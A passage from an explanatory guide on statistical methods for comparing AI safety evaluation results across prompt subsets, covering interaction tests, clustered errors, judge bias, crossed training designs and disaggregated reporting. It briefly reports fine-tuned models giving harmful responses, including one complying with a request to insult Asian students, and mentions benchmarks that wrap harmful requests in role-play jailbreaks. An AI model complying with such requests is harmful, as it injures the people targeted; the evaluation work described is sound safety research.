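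Even with a correct split, near-duplicates make the result look more certain than it is. The variance of 1/(4n) assumes n independent examples. If 1,000 held-out prompts consist of 100 groups of ten near-copies, and the classifier gives the same label to every copy in a group, there are only 100 independent results. An accuracy of 56% then gives z = 1.2, which is not significant, instead of 3.8. For the same reason, a permutation test should shuffle whole groups instead of single prompts.

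When two models have answered different prompts, a classifier may identify the source of an answer from its subject alone, so its accuracy can reflect a shift in prompts as well as in responses. When both models have answered the same prompts, researchers should keep the two answers to each prompt together in either the training set or the test set. In a permutation test, they can randomly swap the two answers to each prompt between the subsets, which leaves the mix of topics in each subset unchanged.

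In large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. With 100,000 held-out examples, an accuracy of 50.5% gives z = 3.2, but the minimum distance it implies is only 0.01. If no classifier could do much better, the harmful-response rates would differ by about one percentage point at most. Two large text datasets almost always differ. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that classifiers could distinguish C4, FineWeb and other pretraining datasets, although all of them consist of filtered web text. A p-value should therefore be reported with the accuracy, the number of held-out examples and the minimum distance.

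### Locating a difference by matching

Once a test has found a difference, the classifier can help locate it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the examples it classifies most confidently and the features it weights most heavily. In a test on machine-learning papers, for instance, words such as "infer" and "markov" identified those on Bayesian inference. But a classifier may rely on one obvious feature and ignore others, so its weights aren't a complete list of the differences.

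Matching lets a researcher check one feature at a time. To match on length, the researcher divides the prompts into narrow length bands, draws equal numbers from both subsets within each band, and discards the rest. The two matched subsets then have nearly the same distribution of lengths. The researcher trains a new classifier on them, because the old one may rely on length and would then do badly even if other differences remained. If the new classifier is much less accurate than the old one was on the unmatched subsets, length accounted for much of the original separation.

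The same procedure works for topic and format. A model can assign each prompt to a topic, and simple rules can detect formats such as lists, quotations or role-play. To match on several features at once, one draws the same number of prompts from each subset for every combination of features, such as short role-play prompts about weapons.

Matching discards examples, and a classifier trained on fewer examples usually does worse. The researcher therefore needs a control classifier trained on a random, unmatched selection of the same size. The table gives invented results for two pipelines that each generated 10,000 harmful test prompts.

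| Matched on | Prompts per subset | Accuracy | Accuracy of same-size control | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 91% | | 0.82 |
| Length | 6,000 | 78% | 90% | 0.56 |
| Length and topic | 3,500 | 74% | 88% | 0.48 |
| Length, topic and format | 2,000 | 58% | 86% | 0.16 |

The smaller sample explains little of the drop, since the control drops by only five points. Length and format seem to explain most of the separation, and topic seems to explain little. Some difference remains after matching on all three, perhaps in word choice.

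The order in which features are matched can change this interpretation. Prompts with lists tend to be long, so matching on length also removes part of the difference in format. Also matching on each feature alone would show how much the features overlap. If matching on length alone lowered the accuracy to 78% and matching on format alone lowered it to 65%, part of the apparent effect of length in the table might be due to format.

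Matched results also describe only the kinds of prompts that both pipelines produce. If one pipeline produces mostly role-play and the other almost none, matching on format discards most of the first subset. The remaining prompts may look alike even though the full subsets test a model in very different ways. The researcher should report how many prompts each match removed and of what kinds.

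## How can one test whether a safety result differs between subsets, and why?

Suppose a team uses data from pipeline A to train a model to refuse harmful requests. The team tests the model before and after training on 400 harmful prompts from pipeline A and 400 from pipeline B. The rate of harmful responses starts at 10% on both subsets, then falls to 6% on subset A and rises to 18% on subset B. The pooled rate rises only from 10% to 12%, although the model has become safer on one subset and more dangerous on the other. This example, which continues below, is invented.

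### The interaction test

The interaction is the change on subset B minus the change on subset A:

D = (18% − 10%) − (6% − 10%) = 12 percentage points

A rate p from n independent responses has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of independent rates add up. The interaction combines four rates, so

Var(D) = (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 400 = 0.00096

The standard error is the square root, 3.1 points, which gives z = 12/3.1, or about 3.9. If the two subsets really changed by the same amount, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 experiments. The pooled change of 2 points has a standard error of 1.6 points and a z of about 1.3. If there were really no pooled change, a result at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

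The interaction's standard error is twice that of the pooled change, because each subset has only half the prompts and the interaction is the difference between two uncertain changes. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many prompts as detecting an overall change of the same size.

Testing each subset separately does not show whether the result differs between them. If one subset's rate rises by 8 points with z = 2.1 and another's by 7 points with z = 1.8, only the first rise is significant at the 5% level, but the two rises are almost equal.

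When the subsets start at different rates, the result can also depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as ratios. If one rate rises from 5% to 10% and another from 20% to 40%, the interaction is 15 percentage points, but there is no interaction on a ratio scale because both rates doubled. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. In the team's case the choice hardly matters, since the rates moved in opposite directions.

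### Prompts from the same seed

The z of 3.9 assumes that the 400 prompts in each subset are independent. As in a classifier two-sample test, prompts written from the same seed break that assumption. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. Let s be the score of a prompt (1 for a harmful response, 0 for a safe one) and s̄ the average over all n prompts. The clustered variance of the average is

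Var = Var(s)/n + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different prompts from the same group, counted in both orders. If scores within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows.

With groups of equal size m and a correlation of ρ between scores in the same group, the sum has n(m − 1) terms that average ρVar(s). The variance is then larger than Var(s)/n by a factor called the design effect:

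design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the team's prompts come in groups of ten, each generated from one seed, with a correlation of 0.2 within groups. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, from 3.1 to 5.2 points, so z falls from 3.9 to about 2.3 and the p-value rises from 0.0001 to 0.02.

The 400 prompts in a subset now carry as much information as 143 independent ones. If the team doubled each subset by writing ten more prompts per seed, the equivalent number of independent prompts would rise only to 167. Writing the additional prompts from 40 new seeds instead would double it to 286.

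A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real results from Anthropic's models. The clustered errors were 1.10 times as large as the ordinary ones for the reading test RACE-H, 1.88 times for the mathematics test MGSM and 3.05 times for the reading test DROP. MGSM repeats each problem in different languages. With ten versions per problem, a ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28.

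The cluster bootstrap reaches a similar answer by simulation. The team draws 40 groups at random from each subset, with replacement, keeps all ten prompts in every group it draws, and recalculates the interaction. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the texts within each group as well and gives more cautious results.

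### Pairing before and after

The calculation so far has treated the results before and after training as if they came from different prompts. Most teams use the same prompts both times, so they can measure the change on each prompt. Miller shows that pairing the results this way lowers the variance of the estimated change whenever the two models tend to do poorly on the same prompts.

The paired calculation requires the number of prompts on which the result changed. Suppose that after training, 24 responses in subset A turn from harmful to safe and 8 turn from safe to harmful. In subset B, 12 turn safe and 44 turn harmful. These counts fit the rates of 6% and 18%. If b prompts get worse and c get better, the variance of the average change is

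[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n

Adding the two subsets' variances gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the interaction and a z of 5.2. With a design effect of 2.8, the standard error rises to 3.8 points and z falls to 3.1. The design effect should come from the changes in each prompt's score rather than the original scores, because changes and scores may have different correlations within clusters. Miller's formula for paired and clustered data calculates this directly, and *evalci* (2026) provides software for such analyses.

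With a standard error of 3.8 points, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of about 11 points. A nonsignificant result would therefore not rule out an interaction of, say, 8 points.

The team could also pair the subsets with each other by giving both pipelines the same seeds. Each seed would then produce one group of prompts in A and one in B, and differences in topic between seeds would largely cancel out.

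All these standard errors treat the prompts as a sample of what the pipelines could produce. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the team cared only about its 800 prompts, the only uncertainty would come from randomness in the model's responses, which it could reduce by collecting several responses per prompt. Extra responses help less for claims about new prompts from the same pipelines. In Miller's example, where prompts range evenly from very easy to very hard, a second response per prompt lowers the variance by a third, and no number of responses can lower it by more than two-thirds.

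### Many subsets

A benchmark with ten subsets has 45 possible pairs. If a team tests all 45 and reports the pair with the largest gap, a small p-value is much weaker evidence of a real difference than it would be for a single comparison chosen in advance.

Holm's method corrects for this. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The team's paired and clustered z of 3.1 has a p-value of 0.002. That would be above the strictest threshold of 0.0011 (0.05/45) if A and B were the most extreme of ten subsets, but below the strictest threshold of 0.01 if the team had planned five comparisons in advance. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports the original p-values next to the Holm-adjusted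 ones for five models.

Combining subsets reduces the number of comparisons but can hide real differences. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) generally recommends a separate group for each combination of factors that might affect performance, although narrower groups need more observations in total.

Hierarchical models offer a compromise between separate estimates for each subset and one estimate for all. They assume that the subsets' true changes vary around a common mean μ with a standard deviation of τ. If a subset shows a change of Z with a standard error of σ, the formula in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the estimate

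μ + (Z − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Suppose the average change over ten subsets is +2 points and τ is 5 points. Subset B changes by +8 points with a standard error of 3.1 points, so its estimate is 2 + 6 × 0.73, or 6.4 points. A subset of 50 prompts with the same rise has a standard error of 8.6 points, so its estimate is 3.5 points. The model pulls the smaller subset's estimate further toward the mean because its rise is more likely to be due to chance.

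Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, software from the UK AI Security Institute for such models. They argue that a separate correction for multiple comparisons is unnecessary because one model estimates all subsets together. Pulling the estimates toward the mean makes extreme false alarms rarer but, unlike Holm's method, doesn't limit the probability of a false alarm to 5%. The result also depends on τ. With only two subsets, the data contain little information about τ, so the researcher's prior assumption largely determines the estimate of τ.

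Their rule for equivalence is riskier because it requires only that one interval lie entirely inside the other. A subset of 20 prompts can have an interval from 2% to 35%, which would contain the interval of almost any larger subset with a low harmful-response rate, simply because 20 prompts give an imprecise estimate. It is sounder to set a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and declare equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method with equivalence bounds of this kind.

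### The noise floor

The noise floor is the size of the difference that appears when nothing of interest has changed. A simple way to measure it is to train a model twice on the same data with different random seeds and calculate the interaction between the two versions.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, measured how much the choice of training examples affects guard classifiers that explain their reasoning before labeling a prompt or response. They drew four random subsets of the training data at each of four sizes and trained a classifier on each subset.

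| Training examples | Mean F1 | Standard deviation over four subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.005 |

Sreedhar and colleagues say that variation falls consistently as the training set grows, but in the overall scores it falls only between 500 and 1,000 examples. Four runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is roughly 0.003 to 0.019 for 5,000 examples and 0.009 to 0.060 for 500.

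Suppose someone compares two pipelines by training one classifier on 5,000 examples from each. With a standard deviation of 0.005 in each classifier's F1, the difference in F1 has a standard deviation of about 0.007. A gap below about 0.014 could therefore be due to chance, and the true threshold may well be higher.

Fraser and colleagues found other sources of noise besides the nine-point range between training seeds. When they tested the same models five times at temperature 0.7, the harmfulness scores varied between tests, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model refused a request to insult Asian students on one attempt and complied on another. The fine-tuned Llama models were also more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a team with one training run could have found the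 opposite. Temperature had no clear effect for Mistral-7B.

A change in harmfulness cancels out of the interaction only if it is the same on both subsets. Suppose retraining with new seeds varies the team's interaction with a standard deviation of 4 points, in addition to the uncertainty from the prompts. For a single run, the standard error becomes √(3.8² + 4²), or 5.5 points, and z falls from 3.1 to 2.2. Averaging over five runs lowers the seeds' contribution to 4/√5, or 1.8 points, whereas adding prompts would not reduce it. If the average interaction over the five runs were still 12 points, z would be 2.8.

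### Judge error

Adding prompts cannot reduce the error from an unreliable judge either. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges label 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the safety score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In this and a second application, standard errors that ignored such sources of variance were 53% to 70% too small.

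An interaction is less sensitive to strictness than a single rate, because a judge that adds the same number of points to every rate leaves the interaction unchanged. The danger is a judge whose errors change with training on one subset only. If h is the true harmful-response rate, s the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and f the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake, the measured rate is

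s × h + f × (1 − h)

Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful responses, and the true rate of harmful responses on subset B is 10% both before and after training. If f, the share of harmless responses that the judge flags, rises from about 1% to 10%, the measured rate rises from 10% to 18%. Training might raise f by changing the format of the responses. In the experiment by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, for example, Llama Guard 3 flagged harmless single-letter replies.

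*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a set of human-labeled responses to correct a judge's bias. To test for an interaction this way, the team would need human labels from both subsets, before and after training. A single set of labels for the whole benchmark would average the judge's errors and hide the increase on subset B.

### A crossed design

Even a reliable interaction does not explain why results on subset B got worse. The team trained the model on pipeline A's prompts, paired with source model A's responses. The model may have learned to refuse only requests phrased like those prompts, or something about source model A's refusals may have caused the failure on subset B.

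A crossed design separates these explanations by training on all four combinations of prompt source and response source. Both source models answer the prompts from both pipelines, with the same instructions. If a filter rejects one model's answer to a prompt, the researchers remove that prompt from both datasets, so the prompts stay identical. They also keep the target model, the number of examples and the number of training steps the same. They train each combination with several random seeds and test every model on both test subsets.

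Let G be the harmful-response rate on test subset B minus the rate on test subset A. Because both rates were 10% before training, G after training equals the interaction. The table gives invented averages over five seeds.

| Training prompts | Responses from source model A | Responses from source model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 12 points | 9 points |
| Pipeline B | −5 points | −6 points |

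Write G_AB for prompts from pipeline A with responses from source model B, and likewise for the others. Three contrasts separate the possible causes:

prompt effect = ½[(G_AA + G_AB) − (G_BA + G_BB)] = 16 points

response effect = ½[(G_AA + G_BA) − (G_AB + G_BB)] = 2 points

combined effect = (G_AA − G_AB) − (G_BA − G_BB) = 2 points

The prompt effect measures how much the gap depends on the origin of the training prompts, averaged over the two source models. The response effect measures how much the gap depends on the source model, averaged over the two sets of prompts. The combined effect measures whether the source model affects the gap more with one set of prompts than with the other.

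If G varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is 1.8 points for the prompt and response effects and 3.6 points for the combined effect. The origin of the training prompts clearly matters here, but the other two effects could be zero. These standard errors apply only to the 800 test prompts used, so a claim about new test prompts would also require resampling whole groups of prompts.

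Comparing the two complete pipelines would have shown a difference of 12 − (−6) = 18 points, but not how much of it came from the prompts. The crossed design still treats each pipeline as a single unit. Pipeline A may differ from B in topic, length or sentence form, and a further experiment would have to vary these one at a time to separate their effects.

Published studies often use half of this design. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions and changed who wrote the answers. Sreedhar and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek-R1, to write the reasoning for two datasets with different prompts, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. They conclude that the prompt distribution has little effect, because the resulting classifiers had almost the same average F1 over several benchmarks (0.841 and 0.846). Their results are less uniform for labeling responses on the two datasets' own test sets.

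| Training data | F1 on WildGuardMix test | F1 on Aegis 2.0 test |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, all | 0.785 | 0.770 |
| Aegis 2.0, all | 0.764 | 0.844 |
| WildGuardMix, 5,000 examples | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| Aegis 2.0, 5,000 examples | 0.765 | 0.740 |

With all the data, each classifier did better on the test set that matched its training data, and the interaction is 0.021 + 0.074 = 0.095. With 5,000 examples, the interaction is −0.004 and the advantage disappears. The 0.095 is far above the noise floor for average scores, but the noise on a single test set is probably larger. The two datasets also define harm differently, so the advantage may come from the larger classifiers learning each dataset's definition rather than from the prompts themselves.

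### Leaving out a subset of the training data

Subset ablation means removing one subset from a training mixture and training again. Unlike leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, it keeps the test prompts the same. Ablation suits large mixtures, where a crossed design would need too many combinations.

Removing a subset also makes the dataset smaller, which can change the result by itself. Fraser and colleagues warn that with a fixed number of epochs, a larger dataset means more training steps. In Sreedhar and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on 500 examples averaged an F1 of 0.746, but one trained on 500 examples for 50 epochs instead of the usual five reached 0.828. That is close to the 0.840 for 5,000 examples at five epochs, which involves the same number of training steps.

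The control run therefore removes the same number of examples at random and keeps the number of training steps fixed. Suppose that in a large mixture, removing pipeline A's data shrinks the gap between the test subsets from 12 points to 3, while removing as many random examples shrinks it from 12 to 10. The best estimate of pipeline A's own contribution is then 9 − 2 = 7 points.

Ablation measures what a subset adds to the rest of the mixture. If two subsets contain copies of the same examples, removing only one may not change the safety result, even though removing both would change it a lot. A crossed design avoids this problem because each training set has only one source of prompts and one source of responses.

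### Reweighting and confounders

Reweighting requires no new training. It gives the test prompts different weights so that both subsets have the same mix of some feature, such as topic. To match subset A's topics, each prompt in subset B on topic t gets the weight

w(t) = share of topic t in A / share of topic t in B

Suppose the team's prompts concern either weapons or fraud, and the harmful-response rate before training was 10% for both topics in both subsets. After training, the results are as follows.

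| Subset | Weapons prompts | Rate on weapons | Fraud prompts | Rate on fraud | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15% | 360 | 5% | 6% |
| B | 200 | 28% | 200 | 8% | 18% |

With subset A's mix of topics, subset B's rate would be 0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 8% = 10%, so the gap would shrink from 12 points to 4. With subset B's mix, subset A's rate would be 10%, and the gap would be 8 points. The two gaps differ because the subsets are 13 points apart on weapons but only 3 on fraud. The researcher should therefore report the gap for each topic and choose the mix that resembles the requests expected in use.

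Reweighting also reduces precision. After subset B is weighted to match subset A, its 400 prompts provide only as much information as about 244 equally weighted prompts. If one subset had no weapons prompts, no weights could make the two comparable.

The greatest weakness of adjusting for differences between subsets is that it corrects only for features the researcher has measured. Topic is one confounder, a feature that differs between subsets and also affects the result. Tests on the texts can find such features, but they cannot show which ones caused the difference in the safety result.

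A subset can look harder than it is when a model's own failures determine which prompts enter it, as in BARC-Bench. Some of those failures are due to chance, so the same model will usually do better on a second attempt. If only subset A were selected this way, its failure rate would tend to fall after any training. Researchers can avoid this error by selecting prompts with one set of responses and measuring the starting failure rate with a fresh set.

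Datasets with the same number of examples can differ greatly in length. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same number of pairs from Dolly and Alpaca, OpenAI charged $37.95 for Dolly and $17.42 for Alpaca because Dolly contains more tokens. Length is therefore a confounder when comparing the two. The list-heavy subsets of Alpaca and Dolly suggest that format is another confounder.

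The label mix is the share of harmful and harmless examples. In training data, it affects how readily a model refuses. In test data, it can change a score even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose a guard classifier flags 80% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. Its F1 score is 0.84 on a subset where half the prompts are harmful and 0.59 on one where 10% are.

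## What does reporting by subset reveal, and what should a report contain?

A pooled harmful-response rate counts every test prompt equally, so the subset with the most prompts influences it most. In their study of fine-tuning on harmless data, Vishnubhotla and colleagues pooled 1,840 harmful prompts from four subsets. They fine-tuned two Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two Qwen-3 models (4 and 8 billion) separately on each of five datasets: Alpaca's general instructions, GSM8K's school mathematics problems, science questions with worked answers, ARC's multiple-choice questions and BoolQ's true-or-false questions.

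| Subset | Contents | Prompts | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-Eval | unsafe prompts in 14 harm categories | 700 | 38% |
| BeaverTails-Intent | prompts with clearly harmful intent | 500 | 27% |
| SORRY-Bench | instructions on 44 unsafe topics | 440 | 24% |
| XSTest, unsafe part | harmful counterparts to prompts that only look dangerous | 200 | 11% |

About 65% of the pool derives from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built from the opening questions of dialogues in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The questions average fewer than 14 words. For the Intent subset, Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o sort BeaverTails prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful, then drew 500 at random from the harmful group. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and agreed with 78. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) instead gives each of its 44 topics the same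 number of instructions.

The clearest disagreement between subsets concerns Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K. By the last epoch, its harmful-response rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. The change in the pooled rate is a weighted sum of the changes on the four subsets:

pooled change = 0.38 Δ(BeaverTails-Eval) + 0.27 Δ(BeaverTails-Intent) + 0.24 Δ(SORRY-Bench) + 0.11 Δ(XSTest)

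If the rate rose by 2 points on both BeaverTails subsets, fell by 4 points on SORRY-Bench and stayed the same on XSTest, the pooled rate would rise by only 0.3 points. For the GSM8K-trained version with the best mathematics score, Vishnubhotla and colleagues report a pooled rate of 6.93%, up from 5.11%. A reader who saw only those two numbers would conclude that the training made the model slightly less safe, and would have no reason to suspect an improvement on SORRY-Bench.

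The size of the disagreement is uncertain. The rates by subset are averages over four LoRA settings, and the paper describes the reversal without testing the interaction. At a harmful-response rate of 5%, a subset of 500 prompts yields only 25 harmful responses, so a difference of one or two percentage points could be due to chance.

Some of the largest changes in the pooled rates probably come from the judge, Llama Guard 3, which flagged many of the single-letter replies that models gave after training on ARC. The harmful-response rate rose from 6.80% to 35.76% for the most accurate ARC-trained version of Qwen-3-8B, and from 27.01% to 48.74% for Qwen-3-4B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the perplexity of the responses next to the safety score. A report could also count incoherent responses separately, since they are neither refusals nor harmful help.

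### Similar averages, different failures

Two models can have almost the same overall rate of unsafe responses but fail on different topics. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) presents DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 harmful prompts in Chinese and English. Three of the 11 models tested, MiniMax-M3, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave unsafe responses to between 18.6% and 20.9% of the prompts. On radiological and nuclear harm, their rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate of the three on suicide and self-harm (20.1%) and the lowest on the broader category of chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons (13.7%).

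Broad categories can hide differences too. The three models were within 0.3 points of each other on crime and violence, but 8.3 points apart on animal welfare, which is part of that category.

The widest of these gaps may be partly due to chance. DiagSafe has 34 categories at the same level as radiological and nuclear harm, averaging about 103 prompts each. With that many prompts, the gap of 14.4 points would have a standard error of roughly 5 points. Across three models and 34 categories there are 102 comparisons, and chance alone could easily produce one gap that large.

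Harm categories group prompts by what they ask for, whatever their origin, so they are not provenance subsets. One source model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote prompts for every category in DiagSafe, so results by category can't show whether a model would do worse on prompts from another source model.

DiagSafe's two main parts, DiagBase and DiagAttack, are closer to provenance subsets because their prompts went through different steps. DiagBase has 2,401 prompts, including direct requests and standard jailbreaks. Li and colleagues made DiagAttack's 1,088 prompts by taking direct requests from DiagBase and hiding each one in a longer task, for example by prescribing a role and a tone. Every model's unsafe rate on DiagAttack was between 1.9 and 8.4 times its rate on DiagBase.

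The overall rate therefore depends on how many requests the builders rewrote. A model with rates of 8% on DiagBase and 42% on DiagAttack would have an overall rate of 18.6%. If the two parts were the same size, its overall rate would be 25%.

### When pooling reverses a comparison

Pooling can make the safer of two models look more dangerous. For example, model X could have a lower harmful-response rate than model Y on both easy and hard prompts but a higher rate overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, a name that *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) traces to a 1972 paper by Blyth.

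| Model | Easy prompts | Rate on easy | Hard prompts | Rate on hard | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 2% | 800 | 20% | 16.4% |
| Y | 800 | 4% | 200 | 30% | 9.2% |

X looks worse because four-fifths of its prompts were hard, compared with one-fifth of Y's. Let w be a subset's share of a model's prompts and h the model's rate on that subset. The pooled difference splits into two sums over the subsets:

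X − Y = Σ ½(w_X + w_Y)(h_X − h_Y) + Σ ½(h_X + h_Y)(w_X − w_Y)

The first sum compares the models' behavior using the same weights for both, and equals −6 points in X's favor. The second is the effect of the different prompt mixes, and equals +13.2 points. Together they give the observed difference of 7.2 points.

Such a reversal can happen only if the models are tested on different mixes of prompts. That could happen if two companies each generate their own test set and publish only a pooled rate. When both models answer the same prompts, each subset has the same weight for both, so a model that is better on every subset is also better overall.

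A pooled result can hide a change even when the prompts are identical. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The researchers found no such effect in the pooled results, but when they separated the questions by context, results in ambiguous contexts were significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

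The weights also matter whenever each model is better on some subsets. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared open models on different subject areas and found that 29.5% of model pairs swapped order between science and "Art & Sports". For such a pair, a benchmark builder could change which model ranks first by changing the number of questions in each area. These results concern general ability, but the same arithmetic applies to safety scores.

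### Three ways to combine subsets

Let subset k have n_k prompts and a harmful-response rate of h_k, and let K be the number of subsets. The usual ways to combine the rates measure different things.

| Summary | Formula | Question | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Σ n_k h_k / Σ n_k | What share of all the test prompts led to a harmful response? | 16.4% | 9.2% |
| Equally weighted | (1/K) Σ h_k | What is the average rate over the subsets? | 11% | 17% |
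| Worst subset | largest h_k | How high is the rate on the subset where the model does worst? | 20% | 30% |

A pooled rate estimates how often users would receive harmful answers only if the test has the same mix of requests as real use. Synthetic benchmarks rarely have that mix, because their builders choose how much each pipeline produces. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) is unusually open about the mix in its benchmark, SafeWebWorld, and gives the number of examples from each source. The benchmark tests models that predict the consequences of an action on a website and then decide whether an AI agent should carry it out, ask the user first, or block it.

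| Source | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic scenarios | 15,913 | 1,627 |
| WebWorld | 6,256 | 592 |
| AgentDojo | 3,235 | 320 |
| PhreshPhish | 2,395 | 247 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 1,724 | 163 |
| InjecAgent | 474 | 51 |
| WASP-style | 3 | 0 |

The synthetic scenarios make up 54.2% of the test set, and Hu and colleagues say that the benchmark does not estimate how common each source is on the public web. Some sources have too few examples to affect a pooled score much. A model that failed all 51 InjecAgent examples would lose only 1.7 percentage points of accuracy.

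Weighting subsets equally prevents a large one from dominating, but the result depends on how the data is divided. Two of the four subsets in the 1,840-prompt pool come from BeaverTails. Together they have 65% of the weight in a pooled rate, 50% if all four subsets count equally, and a third if the two count as one source. A report should therefore use subsets defined before testing, preferably by their recorded origin.

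Hu and colleagues compute accuracy separately for each of the three possible decisions, then average the three with equal weight. Blocking the action is correct in 66.4% of their test examples, so a model that blocks everything has an overall accuracy of 66.4% but an average of 33.3%. This corrects for an uneven mix of decisions, but not of sources.

The worst-subset rate is most relevant when attackers can choose how to phrase their requests, because they can keep using whatever works, but it tends to overstate the true rate. If a model's true rate is 10% on each of five subsets of 50 prompts, the highest measured rate will average around 15%, and with 20 such subsets it will average around 18%. A report should therefore give the worst subset's size and interval. A fresh sample from that subset would give a fairer estimate.

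*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) recommends publishing a measure of evenness next to the overall score. Its entropy-based measure, HARMONY, is higher when a model performs more evenly across the parts of a benchmark. The researchers calculated it for 19 benchmarks, then removed questions from overrepresented areas. Overall scores changed substantially on the benchmarks with low HARMONY and much less on the others. The measure is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which parts a model does badly on.

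### Disaggregated evaluation

Researchers reported results by group long before they tested chatbots for safety. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) use "disaggregated evaluation" to mean reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. To show why this is needed, they describe a dataset with 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B is 90% accurate on this dataset.

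The best-known case is Gender Shades, a 2018 study of three commercial systems that classified faces by gender. The systems made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or darker-skinned people overall, so separate results by gender and by skin color would have understated the problem. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of the images in one existing dataset and 4.4% in another, so the researchers collected their own balanced set. A safety report may likewise need results for combinations of features, such as role-play prompts about weapons from one pipeline.

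Barocas and colleagues also explain why a report should state error rates rather than success rates. Readers tend to see little difference between numbers close to 100%, but a model with 98% safe responses produces twice as many harmful ones as a model with 99%.

Unlike poor performance for a group of people, poor performance on one pipeline's prompts is not in itself unfair to anyone. A difference between pipelines matters for safety if real users or attackers phrase requests in similar ways, or if it makes the evaluation misleading.

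### Objections to reporting by subset

Small subsets give imprecise results, and readers may mistake noise for a real weakness. Pooling hides the uncertainty about each subset without reducing it. Even small subsets can reveal large failures. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested each model with 25 machine-written prompts for each of ten safety policies. On average, 95.7% of responses were safe for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. For a single model, 24 safe responses out of 25 give a 95% interval of about 81% to 99%, and 6 out of 25 give about 12% to 43%. Twenty-five prompts are therefore enough to detect a difference that large, but not a difference of ten points.

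A table of results by policy can still mislead if the prompts for different policies were generated differently. Contreras, whose company sells the tool that wrote the prompts, gave the tool handwritten examples for the hate speech, copyright and sexual content policies. For sexual content, he also added detailed instructions to make the prompts more challenging. A low score on one of these policies might therefore reflect how the tool was prompted rather than a weakness on that topic.

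Selective reporting is a more serious concern. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) describes how someone can search for a way to divide the data that reverses an unwelcome result, then invent a description of the subsets. According to the paper, a division is legitimate when the data came from two sources that somebody had combined for simplicity. Provenance provides such a division, because the origin of a prompt is fixed before any model answers it.

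Testing all the models on the same prompts gives further protection, because a model with a higher pooled rate than another then can't have a lower rate on every subset. A developer could still publish only the favorable rows, so the report should list its subsets in advance and include all of them. It should also label as exploratory any differences found afterwards. Barocas and colleagues make the same distinction, and consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory because confirmatory ones are hard to design.

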